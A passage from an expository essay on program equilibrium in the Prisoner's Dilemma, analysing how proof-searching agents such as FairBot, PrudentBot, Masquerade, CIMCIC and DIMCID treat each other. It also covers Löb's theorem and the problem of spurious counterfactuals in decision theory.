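- PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. A proof in PA+1 that it defects would contradict this, so PA+1 has such a proof only if it is inconsistent.
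- "PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot" is therefore equivalent to "PA+1 is consistent". If PA proved that, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

Barasz and colleagues use PA+2 to establish PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot, for this reason.

The rest goes as before. The revised program cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. Line 1 doesn't apply to PrudentBot, and at line 2 the revised program finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too and each gets 1. Line 1 doesn't apply to FairBot either, because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. The usual argument from Löb's theorem then gives the revised program 2 against FairBot.

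This outcome depends on what the opponent can prove about PrudentBot. If line 1 used PA+2 instead of PA, the opponent would prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and would then cooperate with PrudentBot. PrudentBot would still defect, but it would earn 3 points instead of 1, even though both versions of the opponent cooperate with DefectBot in every spelling.

The version that uses PA doesn't treat all players alike either. Explobot defects against any opponent that PA can prove cooperates with it. PA proves that Explobot defects against CooperateBot, so line 1 applies and this version cooperates with Explobot. PA can prove that too, so Explobot defects and gets 3. Whether an opponent is responsive can therefore depend on which player it faces, even when its treatment of DefectBot stays the same.

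### JustBot

The test can also miss opponents that defect against DefectBot but that you could still exploit. Barasz and colleagues describe one called JustBot, which contains a copy of FairBot's code and cooperates with you if and only if PA proves that you cooperate with FairBot.

DefectBot doesn't cooperate with FairBot, so JustBot finds no proof that it does and defects against DefectBot. But JustBot doesn't check how its opponent will treat JustBot. Consider a program that compares its opponent's text with the copy of FairBot that JustBot uses, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it. The program defects because JustBot's text differs from FairBot's, so it gets 3 and JustBot gets 0.

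JustBot makes the same move as FairBot against every opponent, because both cooperate with you if PA proves that you cooperate with FairBot. The only difference is that this condition concerns the match FairBot is playing, but a different match from the one JustBot is playing. Observing their moves against third parties, including DefectBot, therefore can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires reading the code to see whether the condition concerns how you treat the program itself or how you treat another program.

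A modal agent can't make use of that difference, because Theorem 4.8 requires it to treat JustBot and FairBot alike. If it defected against JustBot while JustBot cooperated, it would do the same to FairBot, which is unexploitable. The program that exploits JustBot therefore has to compare texts. PrudentBot is a modal agent, so it cooperates with JustBot as it does with FairBot, and gets 2.

Duclaux and colleagues include a program, TitForTatBot, that fails in a similar way against a less specialised opponent. It simulates its opponent playing against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. Another of their programs, OBot, cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. CooperateBot does, so OBot cooperates with it, and TitForTatBot therefore cooperates with OBot. But TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot, so OBot defects against TitForTatBot and gets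 3.

### All four combinations occur

The next table shows how each opponent treats DefectBot and how responsive that opponent is. The last column gives the most that any program other than DefectBot can get from the opponent.

| Opponent | Cooperates with DefectBot? | Responsive? | PrudentBot gets | Most available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | Yes | No | 3 | 3 |
| **ExceptionBot** | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2 |
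| **JustBot** | No | No, if you can tell it from FairBot | 2 | 3 |
| **FairBot** | No | Yes | 2 | 2 |

If you know only that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, you could be facing CooperateBot or ExceptionBot. Defecting is right against CooperateBot, but against ExceptionBot it gets you one point less than cooperating would. If you know only that the opponent defects against DefectBot, you could be facing JustBot or FairBot. PrudentBot's error is milder in this case, because it gets 2 points against JustBot when it could have gotten 3.

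### A general result about modal agents

The revised ExceptionBot is an example of a more general result. Barasz and colleagues state that for any two modal agents, either both make the same move against every modal agent, or some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

Such an agent is not hard to construct. Suppose the two agents, *X* and *Y*, make different moves against some modal agent *W*.

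1. Take the case in which *X* defects against *W* and *Y* cooperates with it. For any match between modal agents, some theory in the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on proves the outcome. Choose one that proves that *X* defects against *W*.
2. Let *Z* cooperate with an opponent if and only if this theory proves that the opponent defects against *W*.
3. *Z* cooperates with *X*, since the proof exists. *Y* cooperates with *W*, so a sound theory has no proof that it defects, and *Z* defects against *Y*.
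4. In the other case, *X* cooperates with *W* and *Y* defects. The same construction works if *Z* looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with *W*.

TrollBot, which cooperates with you only if PA proves that you cooperate with DefectBot, has the second form, with DefectBot as *W*.

Let *X* be DefectBot and *Y* be you. If you are a modal agent that cooperates with FairBot, you and DefectBot make different moves against FairBot, so FairBot can serve as *W*. The resulting opponent cooperates with an agent if and only if PA proves that the agent defects against FairBot. It therefore cooperates with DefectBot and defects against you. Someone who relied on the naive inference would expect a payoff of 3 from this opponent but get 1.

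In that example you lose nothing by defecting, because the opponent would have defected anyway. The mistake can hurt you if the opponent instead acts as FairBot whenever it finds no proof that you defect against FairBot. This opponent still cooperates with DefectBot, but it now cooperates with you if and only if PA proves that you cooperate with it, so you could lose mutual cooperation by defecting. PrudentBot gets 1 against this opponent, and FairBot gets 2.

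This second construction doesn't require you to be a modal agent. For any program that cooperates with FairBot, there is an opponent that cooperates with DefectBot and is responsive to that program. You could avoid the problem by defecting against FairBot, but then you would get 1 from it instead of 2.

### Would anyone write such an opponent?

Barasz and colleagues don't expect a JustBot to arise naturally, any more than a TrollBot. They think you will mostly meet agents that don't base their moves on predictions of what others will do, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and agents that use such predictions sensibly, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. If these were the only opponents, cooperation with DefectBot would reliably identify the ones you can exploit. They add that it would be worth finding an elegant way to formalize this reasoning.

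The payoffs give their view some support, because a player who only wanted points would not choose ExceptionBot or JustBot over FairBot. ExceptionBot gets 0 against DefectBot, where FairBot gets 1, and its special rule gains it nothing against any other opponent. JustBot makes the same moves as FairBot but lacks FairBot's protection against exploitation.

But authors make mistakes. A commenter who read the code of several entries in Mennen's tournament found that one, SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, would cooperate with DefectBot because DefectBot's text contains none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". A program might contain these words if it reproduces its own text, runs other code or does several things at once. The same entry cooperated with another program because that program's text contains "quine". *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists the entry last, with 20 points,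 and it came last again on average when a reader ran the tournament another hundred times.

This program's move depends on whether certain words appear in its opponent's code. It cooperates with DefectBot, but it is neither a CooperateBot nor a deliberate trick. To predict its move against you, you would have to check which of those words your own code contains, and you can't infer that from its cooperation with DefectBot.

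A more capable opponent might treat DefectBot as a special case for a better reason. *Yet More Modal Combat* raises the concern that such an opponent might stop to investigate the oddity of meeting DefectBot. If it cooperated in the meantime, it would resemble ExceptionBot without anyone having designed it that way. Imagining a properly announced match removes only part of this worry, because the opponent would still read DefectBot's code and might well wonder why anyone had entered a program that ignores its opponent.

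The argument from what is natural therefore supports a weaker version of step 2. If you have reason to think that an opponent's author was competent and wanted points, then an opponent that cooperates with DefectBot probably ignores its opponents. This is a judgement about the people or processes that produce opponents, so examining the match with DefectBot cannot confirm it.

### DBot

DBot, from Mennen's tournament, does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot, so its whole strategy depends on the naive inference. When the opponent defects against DefectBot, DBot cooperates without checking whether the opponent will cooperate in return.

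Duclaux and colleagues worked out its matches against eight programs, including itself. The table gives their results using the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Two of the programs are new. CupodBot is DupocBot with cooperation and defection swapped, so it cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects against it. EBot, another tournament entry, starts with DBot's test and adds more.

| Opponent | Its move against DefectBot | DBot's move | Its move against DBot | DBot gets |
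|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| **DBot** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| **TitForTatBot** | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| **OBot** | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| **EBot** | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| **DupocBot** | Defect | Cooperate | Unknown | 0 or 2 |
| **CupodBot** | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |

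DBot cooperates with DefectBot, so when two copies of DBot play each other, each concludes that the other is exploitable and defects. Step 1 of the naive inference is true of both copies, but step 3 is false.

The entry for DupocBot is uncertain because of the open problem that also affects PrudentBot when it has a length limit. DBot cooperates with DupocBot only because DupocBot's proof search fails against DefectBot. To cooperate with DBot, DupocBot would have to prove within its own length limit that this search fails. If it can, both cooperate and DBot gets 2.

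Over these eight matches, DBot scores 6 points, or 8 if DupocBot finds its proof. DefectBot, which doesn't read its opponents' code, scores 12 against the same eight programs, including 3 against DBot. One tournament entrant noticed before submitting a simple program that the program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself. The entrant thought this was "not a good sign" but submitted it unchanged.

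DBot is also a counterexample to step 2. It cooperates with DefectBot, but its move depends entirely on how its opponent plays against DefectBot. PrudentBot can still exploit it. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with PrudentBot, while PrudentBot defects against DBot because DBot cooperates with DefectBot. The naive inference reaches a true conclusion here, even though step 2 is false. DBot will cooperate even if you defect against it, but only if you also defect against DefectBot.

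EBot corrects both of DBot's most obvious faults. It defects against any opponent that cooperates with DefectBot. If the opponent defects against DefectBot, EBot cooperates only if the opponent also cooperates with CooperateBot or, failing that, with MirrorBot, an auxiliary program that simulates its opponent and copies the result. EBot therefore gets 1 from DefectBot and 2 from its own copy. But it gets 0 from TitForTatBot, which passes the tests by defecting against DefectBot and cooperating with CooperateBot. TitForTatBot then defects against EBot because EBot defects against CooperateBot. EBot tests its opponent against up to three other programs but never tests how the opponent will play against EBot.

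## Checking that the opponent would treat you as it treats DefectBot

In 2012, a year before the tournament, LaVictoire had already written a program with the test that EBot lacks, in a series of blog posts signed orthonormal. The series, *Decision Theories*, describes an imaginary tournament in which each program receives its opponent's code and the code of the game they are about to play. He wanted one method that would work for all such games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it had to defect against CooperateBot and DefectBot and cooperate with FairBot and its own copies, without special rules for particular opponents.

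### Not Quite Timeless Decision Theory

His first attempt was Not Quite Timeless Decision Theory, or NQTDT. The name refers to Timeless Decision Theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice. NQTDT has three steps:

1. Take the constant programs, one for each possible move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these are CooperateBot and DefectBot.
2. Work out how the opponent plays against each of them, and which of them gets more points.
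3. Make the same move as the more successful one.

The table shows what this leads to, including against ExceptionBot, the invented program that makes an exception for DefectBot's exact code.

| Opponent | CooperateBot gets | DefectBot gets | NQTDT's move | NQTDT gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 3 | Defect | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 0 | 1 | Defect | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | Cooperate | 2 or 0 |
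| **NQTDT** | 0 | 1 | Defect | 1 |
| **ExceptionBot** | 2 | 3 | Defect | 1 |

NQTDT substitutes another program's code for its own and works out the result, without ever supposing that it cooperates or defects itself. This is what orthonormal calls "reasoning about what your opponent would do against some other simpler agent", which he distinguishes from counterfactual reasoning. Each result concerns a match between two fixed programs, so its truth doesn't depend on what NQTDT goes on to do. Programs that reason about their own moves can prove misleading conditionals about the moves they don't make, and NQTDT avoids this problem.

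But the payoffs it compares belong to other programs. DefectBot gets 3 from ExceptionBot, but NQTDT gets 1 by copying DefectBot's move, because ExceptionBot can tell the two apart. The naive inference from the DefectBot test also substitutes another program's payoff for your own.

Two copies of NQTDT defect against each other for a related reason. Each calculates that the other would defect against both constant programs, so CooperateBot would get 0 and DefectBot would get 1. Neither calculation includes the possibility that the other copy might cooperate with a program that cooperates conditionally.

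The entry for FairBot is uncertain because of a problem that orthonormal illustrates with Newcomb's Problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a box only if it predicts that you will take that box alone. NQTDT may take one box because it finds that the predictor rewards a program that always takes one box. But if the predictor can't work out what the more complicated NQTDT will do, it leaves the box empty. Similarly, NQTDT cooperates with FairBot because CooperateBot does well by cooperating, but if FairBot can't prove that NQTDT cooperates, FairBot defects and NQTDT gets 0.

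### TrustingBot and the sanity check

LaVictoire added candidates whose moves depend on the opponent's move, so that copies would cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a candidate can respond to a prediction of the opponent's move in four ways: always cooperate, always defect, do the same, or do the opposite. FairBot is roughly the candidate that does the same.

The program LaVictoire called TrustingBot compares how DefectBot and FairBot do against the opponent, then copies the better one's move with no further check. It is exploitable because its move depends only on how the opponent treats DefectBot and FairBot. JustBot had the same fault, and the same program exploits both. That program cooperates if its opponent's text is FairBot's and defects otherwise. DefectBot gets 1 against it and FairBot gets 2, so TrustingBot copies FairBot's move and cooperates. But TrustingBot's text isn't FairBot's,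 so the other program defects and gets 3, while TrustingBot gets 0.

The remedy, which orthonormal calls a sanity check, is for the program to prove before moving that the opponent makes the same move against it as against the candidate it is about to copy. If it finds no proof, it defects, which is the safe default in this game. Against the program that exploits TrustingBot, the check fails and both programs get 1.

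The check makes a program of this kind unexploitable as long as its theory is sound. The program cooperates only when it copies a candidate that gets more than 1 by cooperating. Such a candidate gets 2, which means the opponent cooperates with it, and the check confirms that the opponent cooperates with the program too.

Adding the check to NQTDT prevents the payoff of 0 against FairBot but doesn't make two copies cooperate, because the only candidates are still the constant programs. If FairBot is also a candidate, each copy needs a proof that the other cooperates, which Löb's theorem can provide.

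### Masquerade and the flaw in its first proof

LaVictoire named the full program Masquerade because it tries on other programs as masks. In the original version, a mask searches for a proof that the opponent will make a certain move, then makes one move if it finds the proof and a possibly different move if it doesn't. CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and AntiFairBot all fit this pattern. AntiFairBot defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates.

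He expected Masquerade and FairBot to cooperate, but the proof failed. FairBot would have to prove that Masquerade chooses a mask that cooperates, which requires ruling out that some other mask gets a payoff of 3 from FairBot. PA can't rule this out, because it can't even prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. He then tried a weaker theory for choosing the mask and a stronger one for the sanity check and the masks. This version cooperated with FairBot but not with its own copies, because the weaker theory couldn't prove that this version cooperates with FairBot.

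AntiFairBot caused a separate problem. If AntiFairBot and FairBot use the same theory, only a stronger theory can prove what they do against each other. Masquerade would need that stronger theory to compare its masks, and FairBot then could not work out which mask Masquerade had chosen. LaVictoire concluded that the approach had failed.

### The repair

Soon afterwards, orthonormal, in *Decision Theories, Part 3.75*, revived Masquerade, keeping only DefectBot and FairBot as masks and revising FairBot. The revised FairBot searches PA, then PA+1, and so on up to at least PA+4. In each theory, it looks first for a proof that the opponent cooperates, then for a proof that the opponent defects. It copies the first move it can prove, and defects if it proves neither.

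The original FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, whereas the revised FairBot defects because it has found a proof that DefectBot defects. Other programs can follow the revised FairBot's reasoning more easily because they no longer have to wait for a whole search to fail. The revised FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation first, which ensures that two revised FairBots cooperate with each other instead of both defecting.

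The repaired Masquerade works like this:

1. For DefectBot and then for the revised FairBot, search the same series of theories for a proof of both moves in its match with the opponent. Record the mask's payoff.
2. Select the mask with the higher payoff. If neither gets more than 1, defect.
3. Otherwise, search for a proof that the opponent makes the same move against Masquerade as against the selected mask.
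4. If the search succeeds, make the mask's move. If it fails, defect.

Each part of the proof has to show that a weaker theory hasn't already proved the opposite, so the theories get stronger as the proof goes on. In this table, "FairBot" means the revised version.

| Result | Theory that proves it |
|---|---|
| Two FairBots cooperate | PA |
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | PA+1 |
| Masquerade's search correctly reports that FairBot and DefectBot both defect | PA+2 |
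| Masquerade defects against DefectBot | PA+3 |
| Masquerade and FairBot cooperate | PA+3 |
| Two Masquerades cooperate | PA+4 |

A commenter found a gap in the fifth result. The argument needs PA+3 to prove that if PA+3 proves Masquerade cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates with Masquerade. But FairBot might already have found a proof in a weaker theory that Masquerade defects. PA+3 could rule this out if it could assume its own consistency, but it can't.

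Another commenter, Benja, closed the gap with an argument inside PA+3:

1. Suppose that PA+3 proves Masquerade cooperates with FairBot, but that FairBot defects.
2. FairBot must then have found a proof in PA+2 or a weaker theory that Masquerade defects. PA+3 has the axiom that PA+2 is consistent, and it can conclude that Masquerade does defect.
3. Masquerade would have cooperated if PA+3 proved that FairBot cooperates with it. So there is a statement that PA+3 doesn't prove.
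4. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so PA+3 is consistent.
5. But PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates, by step 1, and that it defects, by step 2. This is a contradiction, so the supposition is false.

PA+3 doesn't have to assume its own consistency here, because its consistency follows from the supposition that the argument refutes.

### Which opponents Masquerade handles

The next table shows Masquerade's results. DefectBot's and FairBot's payoffs are the ones Masquerade compares when it selects a mask.

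| Opponent | DefectBot gets | Revised FairBot gets | Sanity check | Masquerade gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 2 | Succeeds | 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | Not needed | 1 |
| **Revised FairBot** | 1 | 2 | Succeeds | 2 |
| **Masquerade** | 1 | 2 | Succeeds | 2 |
| **Original FairBot** | 1 | 2 | Fails | 1 |

The original FairBot searches for proofs only in PA, so to cooperate it would have to prove there that Masquerade cooperates. Masquerade acts on the first result it finds about each mask. PA can't rule out that Masquerade first finds a proof that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, in which case Masquerade would select DefectBot and defect. The original FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects, Masquerade's check fails, and both get 1.

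PrudentBot avoids this difficulty because its second condition requires only that there be a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, regardless of what other proofs exist. PA can confirm that such a proof exists. According to Barasz and colleagues, PrudentBot and the original FairBot both cooperate with the revised FairBot.

Masquerade can also cooperate when it could have exploited its opponent. In the comments on his post, orthonormal gives the example of StupidBot, which cooperates with you if and only if PA+4 proves that you cooperate with the revised FairBot. Like JustBot, StupidBot doesn't check how you treat it. Masquerade scores 2 against it, but a version with an added line to defect against StupidBot alone would score 3.

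He had hoped to show that Masquerade's author would never want to add such a line, except where a longer search would have fixed the problem anyway. StupidBot is a counterexample. The sanity check confirms that the opponent will cooperate, which is enough to protect Masquerade, but it doesn't test whether the cooperation depends on Masquerade's move.

### Masquerade against ExceptionBot

Suppose ExceptionBot acts as the revised FairBot when it isn't facing DefectBot. This assumption gives Masquerade its best chance, since Masquerade would get only 1 against the original FairBot in any case.

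1. DefectBot gets 3 from ExceptionBot, and PA proves this by comparing the texts.
2. The revised FairBot gets 2, by the usual argument from Löb's theorem.
3. Masquerade selects DefectBot and searches for a proof that ExceptionBot cooperates with Masquerade.
4. ExceptionBot cooperates with Masquerade only if it finds a proof that Masquerade cooperates. Masquerade defects, so there is no such proof, and ExceptionBot defects.
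5. The check fails, Masquerade falls back on defecting, and both get 1.

The check correctly blocks the conclusion that Masquerade will get 3 because DefectBot does, but it has no effect on the score. After selecting DefectBot, Masquerade defects whether the check succeeds, because DefectBot defects, or fails, because defection is the default. The check can change Masquerade's move only when the selected mask cooperates.

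Masquerade would do better if it did not find the exception. Suppose someone adds a space to the copy of DefectBot's text that Masquerade uses as a mask. ExceptionBot defects against this altered copy, so the copy gets 1. Masquerade then selects FairBot, the check succeeds, and both programs get 2.

A failed check shows at most that ExceptionBot won't cooperate with Masquerade as written, and that program defects in this match. But ExceptionBot would have cooperated with a program that provably cooperated in return.

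### Trying the next-best program

An obvious improvement is to try FairBot when the check on DefectBot fails. A commenter on the post that introduced the sanity check objected more generally that the check covers only the best candidate, although a less profitable one might pass and still beat the default.

LaVictoire thinks of each candidate as a deal offered to the opponent, and his program accepts only the best deal. orthonormal agreed that this can miss workable deals with stubborn opponents. But a program that settles too readily may get less than its opponent would have given. He also noted that two programs that hold out for different deals will reach none, even if both would have accepted a compromise.

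In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DefectBot gets 3 and FairBot gets 2 against both CooperateBot and ExceptionBot, so Masquerade has the same payoffs for both opponents when it selects a mask. If it tried FairBot first, it would get 2 from ExceptionBot, but it would also get only 2 from CooperateBot, when it could get 3.

Trying DefectBot first and FairBot second has another problem. ExceptionBot cooperates with both masks, so both checks search for a proof of the same statement, that ExceptionBot cooperates with Masquerade. If the first check fails, the second can succeed only if it also searches theories that the first did not.

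Suppose the modified Masquerade first checks DefectBot's payoff of 3 using PA alone and, if that fails, checks FairBot's payoff of 2 using theories up to PA+4. If PA proved that ExceptionBot cooperates, the modified Masquerade would defect. But ExceptionBot doesn't cooperate with programs that defect against it, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, the first check therefore fails, and the program goes on to the second.

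To prove that the modified Masquerade cooperates, and so cooperate itself, ExceptionBot must also prove that the search in PA failed, because a successful search would have led to defection. PA can't prove that any search in PA fails without proving its own consistency. An ExceptionBot that falls back on the original FairBot searches only PA, so it never finds this proof, and both programs still get 1. If it falls back on the revised FairBot, it can use stronger theories to prove that the search failed. The argument from Löb's theorem then works, and both get 2.

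Limiting the first check to PA means that it misses some unconditional cooperators. Commenters on Part 3.75 discussed one example, SlowCooperateBot, while comparing Masquerade with the simpler OpportunisticBot, a version of Explobot that exploits opponents whose cooperation has a short proof.

SlowCooperateBot searches PA+1 for a proof that 2 + 2 = 3, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. In practice it always cooperates, but proving this requires proving that PA+1 is consistent. OpportunisticBot finds no short proof, finds a longer one, and cooperates, so it gets 2. The modified Masquerade makes the same mistake, because PA can't prove that SlowCooperateBot cooperates. The ordinary Masquerade searches stronger theories before it defects, and gets 3.

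OpportunisticBot sometimes "regrets it has too much power", which orthonormal disliked. Against SlowCooperateBot, it would have defected and got 3 if it had stopped after the short search.

Delays can also hurt Masquerade. The commenter who proposed OpportunisticBot described SlowFairBot, which goes through a similar pointless search before it acts as FairBot. A suitably strengthened OpportunisticBot cooperates with it, but Masquerade as written runs out of theories before it can establish mutual cooperation, so both defect. LaVictoire suggested stopping the search for a mask earlier and letting the sanity check continue into stronger theories. That helps with SlowFairBot but doesn't change the result against ExceptionBot, because Masquerade still selects DefectBot and defects whether or not the check succeeds.

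## Reasoning about what the opponent would do if you defected

Masquerade gets only 1 from ExceptionBot because it compares what other programs would get, and never considers what it would get itself by cooperating. The obvious alternative is to compare your own two moves. You should cooperate if both of these statements are true:

- If you cooperated, the opponent would cooperate.
- If you defected, the opponent would defect.

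Cooperating then gets you 2 and defecting gets you 1. If either statement is false, defecting gets you more.

CooperateBot fails the second condition and DefectBot fails the first, so you would defect against both, getting 3 from CooperateBot and 1 from DefectBot. FairBot and ExceptionBot meet both conditions, so you would cooperate and get 2 from each, whereas PrudentBot gets only 1 from ExceptionBot. The rule is hard to turn into something a program can check, because one of the two conditions is always about a move you don't make.

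### The matching rule

In formal logic, the material conditional "if A then B" means that A is false or B is true, so it holds whenever A is false. The counterfactual "if you defected, the opponent would defect" is instead a claim about what would happen if you defected, even when you in fact cooperate.

If you read both statements as material conditionals anyway, together they mean that you and the opponent make the same move. This gives the matching rule, which is to cooperate if and only if PA proves that your move is the same as the opponent's. Vladimir Slepnev's post *AI cooperation in practice* describes such a program as a formal version of Yudkowsky's slogan that he would cooperate if and only if he expected the other player to cooperate if and only if he did.

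The rule works against DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so proving that you both make the same move is equivalent to proving that you defect. If PA proved that you defect, the rule would make you cooperate, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, there is no such proof, and you defect.

It also works against a copy. Both programs have the same code and receive the same input, so PA proves that their moves match without needing Löb's theorem. Slepnev also asks about two programs that follow the rule but use different theories and different limits on proof length. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate if there are no limits on proof length and both theories include PA. If PA proves that both programs cooperate, it also proves that their moves match, so both searches succeed and both programs do cooperate.

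You and FairBot cooperate by the same argument as two separately written FairBots. A proof that both of you cooperate would show that your moves match, which you need to prove in order to cooperate, and that you cooperate, which FairBot needs to prove in order to cooperate.

Against CooperateBot the rule fails. Let P be "you cooperate with CooperateBot".

1. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. "We make the same move" is therefore equivalent to P.
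2. The rule now tells you to cooperate if and only if PA proves P.
3. PA can read this off your code, so it proves "if □P, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
5. You find the proof, cooperate, and get 2, although you could have had 3.

The rule's second condition, that the opponent would defect if you did, was supposed to protect you from this. CooperateBot would cooperate even if you defected, so the condition is false as a counterfactual, but it is true as a material conditional because you don't defect. PrudentBot avoids this mistake by testing whether the opponent defects against DefectBot, which actually does defect.

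### Why the matching rule is FairBot again

*Is there only one FairBot?* points out that Slepnev's rule is equivalent to FairBot's. The proof has two halves.

- Suppose PA proves that your move matches the opponent's. Then you cooperate. PA can check that the proof exists, so it also proves that you cooperate, and since the moves match, it proves that the opponent cooperates.
- Suppose PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Then the argument about CooperateBot applies unchanged, so PA proves that you cooperate. It therefore proves that the moves match.

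So you cooperate exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates, which is FairBot's condition. The rule therefore makes the same choice as FairBot, which doesn't take its own move into account, even though the rule seemed to compare the consequences of two moves. It does get 2 from ExceptionBot, as FairBot does.

The same post mentions a condition from James Payor that also turns out to be FairBot's. Payor's program cooperates if and only if PA proves "if PA proves that I cooperate, then the opponent cooperates".

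In an online discussion of PrudentBot, it seemed obvious to one reader that you should cooperate if you can prove that the opponent cooperates if and only if you do. The reader was bothered that PrudentBot's designers nevertheless wanted to defect against CooperateBot. Someone replied that the principle is right for a counterfactual "if", but that the reasoning that leads to cooperation with CooperateBot uses only the material "if", and that nobody had a good formal account of the counterfactual "if". The reader already knew that Löb's theorem was responsible but remained confused.

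The failure against CooperateBot suggests that provability logic falls short of the "genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning" that LaVictoire and colleagues described. It lets you determine exactly which conditionals PA can prove, but these are material conditionals, and some of them hold only because you don't make the move they mention.

### CIMCIC

Since the second condition caused the trouble, you might try dropping it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) introduced a program that does this in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They called it CIMCIC, for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". In the version in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, CIMCIC cooperates if and only if PA proves the material conditional "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates".

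CIMCIC is unexploitable. When it cooperates, it has proved the conditional, and if PA is sound the opponent cooperates as well.

Two identical CIMCICs avoid a stand-off in which each waits for an assurance that depends on the other, because the conditional has the form "if A then A", which PA proves immediately. Critch and colleagues also prove that CIMCIC cooperates with DupocBot when the length limits are large enough, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* adds that it cooperates with PrudentBot.

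CIMCIC also cooperates with CooperateBot. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, and a material conditional is true whenever its second half is, so PA can prove "if CIMCIC cooperates, then CooperateBot cooperates" without Löb's theorem. CIMCIC checks only what happens if it cooperates, so it never checks what it could get by defecting.

Without limits on proof length, CIMCIC cooperates with no more opponents than FairBot does, even though it needs to prove a weaker statement. If PA proves "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates", then CIMCIC cooperates. PA can verify that CIMCIC cooperates, so it also proves that the opponent cooperates, which is all FairBot needs. Conversely, any proof that the opponent cooperates also gives CIMCIC the conditional it needs.

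### The choice between $1 and $10

You lost one point against CooperateBot because you relied on a conditional that was true for the wrong reason. LaVictoire shows in *Decision Theories* that the same kind of mistake can occur without an opponent. He considers a program, which he calls Naive Decision Theory, that supposes each of its possible moves in turn, tries to deduce the payoff, and makes the move with the highest deduced payoff.

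Give this program a choice between *a*, which pays $1, and *b*, which pays $10. It ought to prove "if I choose *a*, I get $1" and "if I choose *b*, I get $10", and then choose *b*. But another course of events is just as consistent:

1. The program proves that it chooses *a*.
2. It proves "if I choose *a*, I get $1".
3. It proves "if I choose *b*, I get $0".
4. It compares $1 with $0 and chooses *a*.

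The conditional in step 3 is true as a material conditional because the program doesn't choose *b*. LaVictoire calls such a statement a spurious counterfactual. It is always about a move the program doesn't make, so playing the game never reveals that the prediction was wrong.

Slepnev showed that someone could write a program that finds the strange proof before the natural one. Let S be the statement "if I choose *a*, I get $1, and if I choose *b*, I get $0". The program looks for a proof of S before doing anything else.

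1. If PA proves S, the program finds the proof and chooses *a*.
2. Once it chooses *a*, both halves of S are true, the second because the program doesn't choose *b*.
3. PA can follow this, so it proves "if □S, then S".
4. By Löb's theorem PA proves S, and the program takes the $1.

Every proof in this search is valid. Another contributor showed that the game's code can be written to mislead a program whose own search is sensible.

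LaVictoire considers some quick repairs. One is to forbid the program to use any statement about its own choice, but it may still prove a statement about numbers that encodes its choice, and no program can recognise every such encoding. Another is to have the program deduce only the opponent's move and read the payoffs from a table. He couldn't see how an opponent would exploit that program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it could still defect against its own copy if it found a proof of "if I cooperate, my copy defects".

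### DIMCID

Critch and colleagues designed DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent") to pre-empt exploitation, but it has this fault. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates.

Critch and colleagues give mutual cooperation as the outcome when DIMCID plays CooperateBot. That is what you would expect if the conditional were a counterfactual, since CooperateBot wouldn't defect in response to cooperation. But the conditional is material, and DIMCID in fact defects:

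1. CooperateBot never defects, so "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects" is equivalent to "DIMCID defects".
2. DIMCID therefore defects if and only if PA proves that it defects.
3. By Löb's theorem PA proves this, and DIMCID defects.

DIMCID gets 3, but only because it defects against every opponent. Let S now be "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects". If PA proves S, DIMCID defects, which is enough to make S true. Löb's theorem then gives a proof of S whoever the opponent is. So DIMCID also defects against FairBot, which defects in return, and both get 1.

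DIMCID always defects, as DefectBot does, but its program is longer. The version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch and colleagues use throughout, gives the same result when the limit is large. They list DIMCID's match against DupocBot as an open problem, but the theorem also shows that both defect.

### Making the move you have proved you won't make

One remedy for spurious counterfactuals looks perverse at first. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes a program for updateless decision theory, or UDT, a proposal by Wei Dai on which an agent chooses as if it were choosing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. The oracle is an imaginary device that tells the program whether a proof exists. The program works in three steps:

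1. If PA proves that you won't make some move, make that move.
2. Otherwise, for each move, find a payoff for which PA proves "if I make this move, I get this payoff".
3. Make the move with the highest payoff.

People call step 1 "playing chicken". If PA proved that you won't choose *b*, you would choose *b*, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it never proves that you won't make a particular move.

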